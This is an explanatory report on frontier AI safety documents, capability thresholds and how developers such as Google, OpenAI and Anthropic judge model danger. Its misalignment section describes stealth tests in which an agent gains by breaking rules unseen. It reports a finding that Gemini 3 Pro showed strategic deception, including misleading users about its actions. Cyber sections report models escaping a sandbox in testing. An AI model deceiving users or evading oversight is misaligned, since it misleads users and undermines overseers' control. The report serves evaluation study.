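# Safety documents published with frontier AI models: what they contain and how far they inform deployers

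## What safety documents come with a frontier model, and whom are they written for?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A company that releases one usually publishes safety documents with it or soon afterwards, explaining how it trained the model, what harmful or unwanted behaviour it found in testing, and which measures limit the damage. Some of these documents are structured summaries that take a few minutes to read. Others are book-length and deal mainly with dangers that most of the company's customers will never encounter, such as help with biological weapons.

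The developer is the company that trains the model and publishes the documents. A deployer builds the model into a product or uses it in its own operations, and the end user is whoever deals with the result. For example, a firm that supplies online shops with a customer-service agent might rent a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic rather than train one, then add its own instructions, a connection to each shop's order records and the power to issue refunds. The firm is the deployer, and a shopper asking about a lost parcel is the end user. The documents use these words differently, because AI companies often call their customers "developers". In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company hoped that fuller information would help "developers", meaning deployers like this firm, build more robust products downstream.

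### The kinds of document

The model card is the shortest kind of safety document. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes its cards on its *Model cards* index page as "simple, structured overviews" of a model's design and evaluation. Their stated purpose is to give essential information on known limitations, mitigations and safety performance. One of its recent cards, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), starts by describing the model, the earlier model it derives from and the inputs it accepts. Google has also published more detailed technical reports, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) likens to academic papers.

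A system card is longer than a model card and covers more than the trained model. According to Saman Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (2026), a model card is meant to help people understand and use a model, while a system card is meant to explain how the developer assessed, constrained and released a whole system, including the filters and usage rules around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, first covers the model's responses to forbidden requests, health advice, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and biases. It then covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

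The critical-capabilities report covers whether a model has become dangerous in some specific way. Google publishes this report separately, while OpenAI and Anthropic include the same kind of finding in their system cards.

Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report, which is not tied to the launch of any one model. In the first, the *Risk Report* (2026) of February, the company said it expected to publish one every three to six months and explained what its system cards leave out. A system card concentrates on what a model can do, while the risk report weighs those abilities together with the company's security and safeguards, covers all of Anthropic's models, including those it runs only internally, and gives an overall level of risk for each kind of catastrophe.

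All of these documents depend on the developer's safety framework, a standing policy in which it sets out in advance which abilities would worry it and what it will do when a model acquires them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks and has revised often since September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the third revision in ten weeks. Readers can therefore understand a verdict in a system card only by checking it against the version of the framework in force at the time.

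A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a model card or a system card. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls itself "this model card" in its introduction. Samadi notes that Google's model cards have often held the safety and deployment material that other companies would put in a system card.

### Capability thresholds

The frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could do the work of experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos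 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. Such a finding determines the safeguards and need not prevent a release. Anthropic released this model both as Fable 5.1, for general use with extra restrictions in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.1, for vetted users with looser restrictions. OpenAI's levels are named High and Critical. Google has Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and, below them, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for significant risk short of a CCL, and it uses its own testing procedure to decide when a model has reached one.

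Deployers will mostly notice a threshold through the filters that come with it. Anthropic warned that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, would still block some harmless requests. An agent that gives technical support for a network equipment maker will quite possibly trigger these classifiers, though one that answers questions for a shoe shop may never do so.

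### From the short card to the long report

Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors proposed the model card in 2019 as a document for people who would use a model. As Samadi recounts, they wanted every trained machine-learning model to come with a short document reporting the model's intended use, test results and ethical considerations. They were particularly concerned about models that work well for one population or setting and badly for another.

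In 2022 Meta published a prototype "system card" for the ranking of posts on Instagram, reasoning that such a product contains many models, along with rules and design choices that a card for one model cannot capture. OpenAI adopted the name for its GPT-4 document in 2023 but changed the contents. The GPT-4 card covered hallucinations, bias, cybersecurity and whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. An outside group, ARC, tested for this last ability and found that the model probably lacked it. More than fifty experts took part in the wider adversarial testing. OpenAI warned readers that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete.

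Developers then tied the cards to safety frameworks. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI published a scorecard of risk levels, and its rule was not to deploy a model whose risk remained high after mitigation. According to Samadi, OpenAI treated GPT-5 in 2025 as having "high" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered additional safeguards rather than preventing release. Anyone comparing an old card with a new one has to watch for this change in what "high" means, since the word now appears in the cards of models on general sale.

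Google began publishing long reports later. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite earlier public promises of transparency. A week after the article, Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which the company said that a technical report would follow and that it would publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals.

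These documents have quickly grown longer since. The assessment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework begins on page 32 of the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, and on page 71 of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated eight weeks later. Nearly all of the extra pages before the assessment cover alignment (whether the model does what its makers and users intend) and monitorability (whether an overseer can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning). Both cards have about a page on hallucinations.

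### What a reader finds on launch day

Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 came with three documents. Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa wrote a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), on the company's approach to the model's safety and security. Google DeepMind's index dates the Argon model card to the same day, 13 October. The third and much the longest is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Its table of contents gives a good idea of where the effort went:

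| Part of the Argon report | Pages |
|---|---|
| Introduction and executive summary | 5–7 |
| Mitigations: training, safeguards during use, monitoring, trusted access | 8–12 |
| Frontier Safety: overview, test methods, outside testers | 13–20 |
| Frontier Safety: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 21–32 |
| Frontier Safety: cybersecurity | 33–39 |
| Frontier Safety: harmful manipulation | 40–54 |
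| Frontier Safety: safeguards against misuse | 55–62 |
| Frontier Safety: loss of control, including alignment | 63 to beyond 92 |

The Frontier Safety chapter takes up 80 of the 88 pages from the introduction to page 92. Some of it would be useful to the customer-service firm. On page 92, in the alignment assessment, Google discusses "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", where a model meets the letter of a task but misses its point, or does more than anyone asked. An agent that can issue refunds could fail in these ways. But the section on post-launch monitoring and account enforcement, where a paying customer might hope to learn what could get it cut off, is less than a page long, since the next topic also starts on page 10.

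These proportions are reasonable for a report on severe risks, and Google covers limitations and everyday safety performance in the model card. But a card may refer readers to another document for this information. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks online platforms' terms and policies, quotes the Gemini 3.1 Pro card as sending readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for known limitations. Similarly, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safety documentation for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

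For GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, a customer would probably start with the announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Safety and alignment is the sixth of its seven headings, after office work, web design, coding and cybersecurity and just before the prices. The full account is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the Deployment Safety Hub website as a series of linked pages with a change log and a PDF of the whole card. Readers can go straight to one topic, but it helps to check the list of sections first because OpenAI has rearranged them. The Preparedness assessment, which came after seventy pages of other material in the GPT-6 Astra card, is now near the front.

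Anthropic divides the material in yet another way, among an announcement, a system card and a risk report. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) has a short passage on safety and refers readers to the system card for details. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model opens with an executive summary arranged by subject, and two of its headings, "safeguards and harmlessness" and "agentic safety", are close to what the customer-service firm needs. The summary rates the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model as "low" in one line and cites Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the argument. That report came out more than five weeks before Opus 5.5 and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), has 186 pages.

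### The audiences

Few of those pages are written for product builders. Samadi lists the readers a system card has to satisfy, whose needs barely overlap. Policymakers and civil-society groups look for claims they can assess. Safety researchers compare evaluation methods, journalists need an account of risk they can cite, and business customers want assurance. The developer's own staff need the public version to remain coherent.

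Some of these readers visibly influence what the documents contain. Laws in several places now affect what developers publish, and Anthropic wrote in its February report that the document might meet some regulatory requirements and that separate papers would address the rest. The documents also give researchers enough detail to dispute. Three members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined a single section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The press looks for news, and SiliconANGLE led its coverage of the same report with the existence of an unreleased model. Other material is there for people who read the document after an accident. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards at length, remarked in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026)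 that much of a card has to be there "in case something goes wrong" and looks exactly as one would expect, and he skips those parts.

A deployer gains something from sharing a document with such readers. The customer-service firm could not check a claim about biological weapons itself, but specialists with the time and training can do so in public. However, the document gets longer with each audience it serves, and very little of the material is sorted by who needs it. It also combines different kinds of evidence. Samadi points out that a benchmark score, a weakness found by a hired attacker and a note that a safety board approved the release support quite different conclusions, yet in smooth public prose all of them can sound like findings of safety. A product manager with a launch date may miss the differences that a specialist would notice out of habit.

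Useful facts can also appear where a deployer is unlikely to look. The customer-service firm would want to know whether it can make the model stop and ask before it moves money. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explains that customers who build on the model can write their own policy for when it must ask for confirmation while operating a computer, and reports test results for financial transactions. The passage is on page 10, between a test of accidental data loss and the results on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent), and in it OpenAI calls the customer who writes the policy a "developer".

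## How does a critical-capabilities report decide whether a model is dangerous?

A critical-capabilities report judges whether a model has reached a capability threshold for a given severe danger. Nobody can test directly whether a model would contribute to a catastrophe, so the verdict depends on estimates, substitute tests and expert judgement. Google DeepMind's reports are easy to follow because they explain these more or less in order. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November with the model, uses 25 pages to cover every step from the choice of risks to the decision to release.

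### From a risk to a verdict

Google first considers a wide range of harms that its models could cause and identifies those that might be severe. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was in force, and the company had chosen four domains: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research and development, where the concern is AI that speeds up or takes over the building of more AI. Google also examines misalignment, but treats this work as exploratory.

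The next step, threat modelling, is to work out how a model could lead to harm in each domain. Google had the most evidence in cybersecurity. Its staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and split each into seven phases. They then asked one or two specialists per case what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI might automate. For CBRN, they drew on published literature, case studies and expert surveys. Google describes the resulting estimates of harm as "highly uncertain" because there is little history to learn from, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention. It made no numerical estimate for machine learning research because it considered the dangers too abstract and too new to quantify. They include malicious groups building harmful AI more easily and progress too fast for institutions to follow.

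Google derives its Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs, from these scenarios. To set one, it identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to make them possible if nobody added safeguards. A CCL therefore describes the model without safeguards, and a model that has reached one may still be reasonably safe in the form customers receive.

A model reaches CBRN Uplift Level 1 if it gives people with modest resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Cyber Uplift Level 1 requires "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to have the same result. Uplift is measured against what people could do without the model, so a model that recites a dangerous fact provides very little if a short web search would find the same fact. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.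 In an invented example, if a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the additional expected harm would be ten deaths a year. Neither definition gives a figure for expected harm, so a test score alone cannot show that a model has reached the level.

Google looks for signs of these abilities with what it calls early warning evaluations. It runs them for the first external release of a new frontier model, and again for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Because a model can improve between assessments, Google sets an alert threshold, a test result indicating that the model may reach the CCL before the next risk assessment. Google examines a model more closely if it crosses this threshold, but crossing it is not a finding that the model is dangerous.

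Specialists in each field then review the evidence and decide, allowing a safety margin for whatever the tests and threat models may have missed. Because of this margin, when the evidence does not rule out that a model has reached a CCL, Google designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. This designation is easy to misread, because it does not mean that anyone has shown the model is at the CCL. For example, a model could receive it if it helped a good deal with most stages of a scenario and the specialists could not agree whether a novice could manage the rest.

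Outside groups also test the model, using methods they choose themselves. Google's specialists compare the groups' findings with the internal ones before they reach a verdict. The report does not identify most of these groups, so readers have to trust that they have the necessary expertise.

Google decides last whether to release the model, using the "risk acceptance criteria" in the framework. It found Gemini 3 Pro below every CCL, judged the model acceptable to deploy on that basis, and approved the launch through its internal processes.

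### The Gemini 3 Pro results

Google's verdict was the same in every domain, but the evidence behind it was of very different kinds.

| Domain | Main result | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate answers, some of them usable, but generally too little that was new or complete | Not reached | Not reached |
| Cybersecurity | 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first set; 0 of 13 end to end in the second | Reached | Not reached |
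| Harmful manipulation | More persuasive than printed arguments, but no significant gain on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached | Not reached |
| Machine learning research | Better than Gemini 2.5 models, mostly on two tasks | Not reached | Not reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges; 1 of 4 stealth challenges | None given | Not reached |

#### Cybersecurity

Gemini 3 Pro set off an alert in only one domain, cybersecurity. Google and an outside partner had built 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, each testing one skill an attacker would need. Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it over the alert threshold. It found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google's specialists read the transcripts, concluded that it could probably have succeeded without one, and counted both as solved.

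Google counted a challenge as solved if any one of the model's attempts succeeded, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each. If a model succeeds on a proportion *p* of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would have about a 53% chance of solving a challenge in 75 attempts, but about a 10% chance in ten. This rule is sensible when looking for danger, since a patient attacker can also try many times, but it means that the score of 11 out of 12 is not the share of attempts that succeeded. Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro longer runs and better tools than earlier models, and it warns that the generations are not strictly comparable.

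Google had expected the first set to become too easy and had developed a harder one with the same partner. The 13 new challenges simulate whole attacks with several successive stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from beginning to end, and Google cited these preliminary results as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

How reassuring this is depends on how far the model got in the challenges it failed, which the total doesn't show. A model could complete most of the stages in every challenge, fail one each time and still score zero. A person with some skill might then do the missing stage by hand, and the CCL is about uplift to people rather than attacks that a model carries out alone. Google said it hoped to report more details of the second set later. The outside testers' findings partly support its verdict. They found the model quicker than people at certain well-defined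 tasks but weaker on hard ones.

#### Biology and the other CBRN fields

Google based its CBRN verdict on several tests, each of which comes a little closer than the last to measuring whether a person could do more harm with the model than without it.

Multiple-choice questions are the least direct test of whether a model is dangerous. They measure whether it has knowledge that a threat actor would need, which Google treats as necessary but not sufficient for harm. A high score is therefore only weak evidence of danger, though a low score is mildly reassuring. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and notably on the part about cloning scenarios. Its score on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories did not change significantly.

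Open-ended questions show whether a model's answers would be useful in practice. Google wrote them to cover actors with different aims, equipment and resources, and examined the answers for accuracy, novelty and detail. The answers were generally accurate, but they contained little that was not already on the web and consistently lacked the detail that people with modest resources would need. Where the model did help, it mostly saved time.

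In red-teaming, experts play the attacker. They work through a scenario stage by stage, try to extract useful help from the model, and compare what they get with a summary of what the internet alone would provide. The experts found minimal uplift in all four fields. Nuclear questions were a partial exception because the answers were generally accurate and actionable, but those answers also added little to public sources.

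None of these methods involves anyone doing laboratory work. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down, so a model that explains a procedure well may be of little help to someone who has never done one. Google calls the gap between model tests and real-world risk an open question, so it also considered early results from a randomised controlled trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded. The trial measured how well novices did physical laboratory tasks in a biological threat scenario, comparing those who had access to language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with those who had only the internet.

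A trial like this is the most direct evidence of uplift in the report, because it measures what people manage to do. Without random assignment, more capable or determined participants might end up with the models and make them look more useful than they are. But Google gave no figures from the trial, called the results preliminary, and had them only for an older model. It listed the trial among the evidence that did not show severe uplift from Gemini 3 Pro, and readers can't tell how much weight Google gave it.

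The outside testers came to similar conclusions. In chemistry and biology, they found that the model might save time for technically trained users, while less trained users got minimal help and were sometimes worse off. The CCL refers to actors with low to medium resources, so saving trained users some time counted little toward reaching it. In the radiological and nuclear fields, other testers rated the potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four steps on a scale that ends in "catastrophic". Google found this consistent with its own results. A report can include both "moderate" and "CCL not reached" without contradiction, because the rating describes a general potential for misuse and the CCL a particular level of additional harm.

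#### Manipulation

To reach the manipulation critical capability level (CCL), a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google tested this on 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured how much participants' opinions changed and whether they were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

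On most measures, the chatbots changed people's minds or behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. But Gemini 3 Pro's effect was not significantly larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and its results were not near the alert threshold. Google calls both the CCL and the assessment exploratory. An online study of this kind can also provide little evidence about how a model would affect someone who talks to it every day for a year.

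Google also measured how often the model used manipulative cues, whether or not they worked. A chatbot played a user with a decision to make, and Gemini 3 Pro gave it advice. Gemini 3 Pro used these cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when simply asked to help the user decide. This did not affect the verdict, because the CCL concerns how well manipulation works, and Google saw no sign that the extra cues made the model more effective. But a company that wants a model to help shoppers choose between two products might care more about how often it uses manipulative cues when simply asked to help than about the CCL.

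#### Machine learning research

Two CCLs cover machine learning research. A model reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

The evidence for both came from RE-Bench, seven research tasks that would each take a human engineer several hours. Google left out two that needed internet access and gave Gemini 3 Pro 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five, counting the best attempt for most tasks. The model scored roughly twice as high as Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the rest. Its total score was substantially below the alert threshold.

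Google did not measure acceleration separately. It reasoned that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does poorly even there is unlikely to be speeding up the whole field. The argument works well for a low score, but if a later model did very well, Google would need other evidence, because success at five short tasks would not show that a model could replace a research team.

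#### Misalignment

The misalignment tests measured two abilities that a model would need to escape human control: situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use details of its own setting, and stealth, which is the ability to get around basic oversight. The lower of the two misalignment CCLs applies when Google cannot rule out that a model with these abilities could end up "significantly undermining human control". Uncertainty is therefore part of how this level is defined, as well as part of the judgment about whether a model has reached it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, and Google concluded that it lacked the necessary skills.

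One of the stealth challenges closely resembles the customer-service product described earlier. The model plays a support agent that must resolve as many tickets as possible while following rules for handling each type. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. An agent therefore scores highest if it learns when it can break the rules without being caught.

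The outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Deception here includes misleading a user or developer about what the model has done. Google's specialists agreed that this could affect users in rare situations that might come up when agents do real work, but they considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation.

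That is a reasonable answer to the question Google was asking. A firm whose agent issues refunds has a different question, because an agent that falsely tells a shopper it has sent the money is a serious problem for the firm long before it threatens human control. The finding appears on page 17, under a heading with the verdict "CCL reached? No".

#### Safeguards below the threshold

Google added safeguards for CBRN and cybersecurity even though the model had reached neither CCL. It aimed to block responses that would concretely help with an attack and allow those that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. For instance, the model is supposed to analyse publicly known vulnerabilities and discuss defensive coding. Deployers may therefore encounter filters even on a model that is below every CCL.

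### How the biological alert disappeared

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think three months before the Gemini 3 Pro report. Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1, and Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical capability level (CCL). In November, Google wrote that later analysis had confirmed it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold.

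Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, beat Deep Think on the cloning questions and showed no significant change on the virology test, so the difference in verdicts does not show that it knew less about biology. The framework had changed between the two verdicts. Version 3 appeared in September 2025, and Google DeepMind explained that under it the company looks more directly at the additional harm to expect in the real world and less at a model's capability in isolation. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise wrote, in its post introducing version 3, that it had "sharpened" the CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment.

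A good argument for the change is that a model can get better at answering biology questions without making an attack any more likely, and alerts triggered by every gain in knowledge would soon stop being useful. The change also did not eliminate all alerts. Gemini 3 Pro still reached an alert threshold in cybersecurity under the new framework, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had under the old one.

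The drawback of the new definition is that the verdict depends more heavily on estimates that Google itself calls highly uncertain. Outsiders can rerun a published multiple-choice test, but they are much less able to check a judgement about expected harm. Google wrote both definitions, and the report does not give a verdict on Gemini 3 Pro under the old framework, which would have let readers separate the effect of the model from the effect of the rules. However, Google kept its biological safeguards in place as a precaution, so the change in the verdict may have made little practical difference to deployers.

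### Version 3.1 and the tracked levels

Google has issued four versions of the framework in 23 months, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. The latest, version 3.1, took effect on 17 April 2026 and introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). Version 3 had no category for a model that posed a significant risk but had not reached a CCL. Google might add safeguards, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, but the formal verdict was still "not reached". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes TCLs as levels at which a risk has become significant and Google begins a proportionate process of assessing and mitigating it.

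A model would normally reach both an alert threshold and a TCL before it reached a CCL, so the two are easy to confuse. An alert threshold is a test result that Google uses to decide when to look more closely, whereas a TCL is a level of risk that matters in itself. A model could in principle stay at a TCL for years without coming near the CCL, and Google would still have to deal with the risk it posed.

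Only some domains have a tracked level (TCL). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for TCLs "where relevant". In the report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google assessed the model against TCLs for CBRN and for loss of control, the heading that now covers both misalignment and machine learning research. The cybersecurity and manipulation chapters have sections only on CCLs, so the absence of a TCL there is not evidence that the model fell below one.

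Version 3.1 also raised the security standard for misuse risks. According to the same outside summary, Google's new "Security Level 2+" starts from a level defined by RAND, a research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Someone who stole a model could run it without Google's filters and monitoring, so preventing theft becomes more important as a release depends more on those safeguards.

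### Gemini 4 Argon

When Google released Argon in October 2026, it could not rule out that the model had reached the biological and cyber CCLs. It based the release on safety cases for the model's safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google had argued that Gemini 3 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm, but for Argon it had to argue that the safeguards would prevent people who wanted to misuse such an ability from using it.

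This second argument needs different evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows its chapters on the model's capabilities with one on misuse safeguards, which deals with cybersecurity and CBRN but has no section on manipulation. Part of the safeguards chapter concerns coverage, or whether the safeguards catch the kinds of request they should. The rest concerns robustness, including how severe a jailbreak is when someone finds one. A safeguard can have one without the other. For example, a filter might catch every plainly worded request for help with a weapon but miss the same request in disguise, while another might be very hard to bypass but not built to detect a certain kind of attack.

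Google also released the model in stages. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported on 30 September that people who protect computer systems would get it first. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced its general release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. Giving defenders a head start makes sense for a model that might help attackers, because defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses, but two weeks gives them little time to do so.

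Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but found that AI was taking over some components of the work, with people still involved. Google now considers how research is actually going as well as test scores, which partly fills the gap that RE-Bench left in the Gemini 3 Pro report.

A finding of "cannot rule out" gives a deployer reason to turn from the capability chapters to the safeguards, the part of Google's argument that directly affects a product. The customer-service firm's agent should seldom set off the filters, so the firm could reasonably use the time to check whether the agent tells shoppers the truth about their refunds.

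## Do other developers' thresholds mean the same thing?

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta test for many of the same dangers as Google, but they set their thresholds at different points and usually give them different names. Even when two companies use the same word for a threshold, it can have quite different consequences for whether a model goes on sale.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up the development of further AI). Each category has a lower threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. In November 2026, OpenAI applied the framework to two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, both models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and only Astra is High in self-improvement.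 Four months earlier, OpenAI had treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and found none of them High in self-improvement.

Anthropic has no single scale of this kind. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, another for AI research, and a separate rating for the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe.

### Biological and chemical weapons

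OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions are closest in biology. OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Anthropic's CB-1 concerns help for people with only basic technical training. The upper thresholds are also similar. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved Critical for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement. Anthropic's CB-2 also concerns new weapons and expert-level work.

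OpenAI's High rating can be a precaution. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way, but it treated the model as High and activated the safeguards. This is much like Google's "cannot rule out", except that OpenAI's label does not show the uncertainty.

The GPT-6.2 card has separate sets of tests for the High and Critical ratings in biology. Mowshowitz found that scores had slipped slightly on the High tests and shown a small net gain on the Critical tests. He doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating, though without much confidence.

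The card also describes some newer tests, several of which *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) picked out. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis, and OpenAI compares its estimates with 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory.

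Another test, by Sequitur Research, simulated several weeks of laboratory work. Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results. It received no human guidance after the start and had to recover from its own mistakes. OpenAI wrote that it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift in this test, so even a very high score would not by itself change the verdict. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced laboratory, so it is a poor guide to what a novice could do.

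Two experts in pandemic science also tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of Astra without its usual restrictions, but it struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or new. That is reassuring, but the experts deliberately used short, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might. The Critical threshold, at least as OpenAI worded it in 2025, partly concerns help to experts, who could ask much better questions.

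Anthropic's evidence on CB-2 includes a trial with people, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Each participant used Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, on one of two research scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

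The model therefore saved a great deal of time, more than its predecessor had. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimating how new small variations were. These failures matter for CB-2 because an expert's judgement about which ideas will work is much of what a weapons programme would otherwise lack.

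Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not meet CB-2. Meeting it would have been a first for the company, so Opus 5.5 had evidently not met it either. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. He described the general method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", and said that it usually produces good decisions.

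### Cybersecurity

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

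GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to receive the rating. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had them. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test with 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

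Specialists then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain malicious web pages, and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" systems, and these tests covered only two. Like Google's verdicts, OpenAI's is an expert judgement, and it was based on all of the evidence together.

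The GPT-6.2 card has its own tests for Critical cybersecurity, and some outside evidence arrived two weeks after its release. For AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. Security specialists had reviewed its design. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

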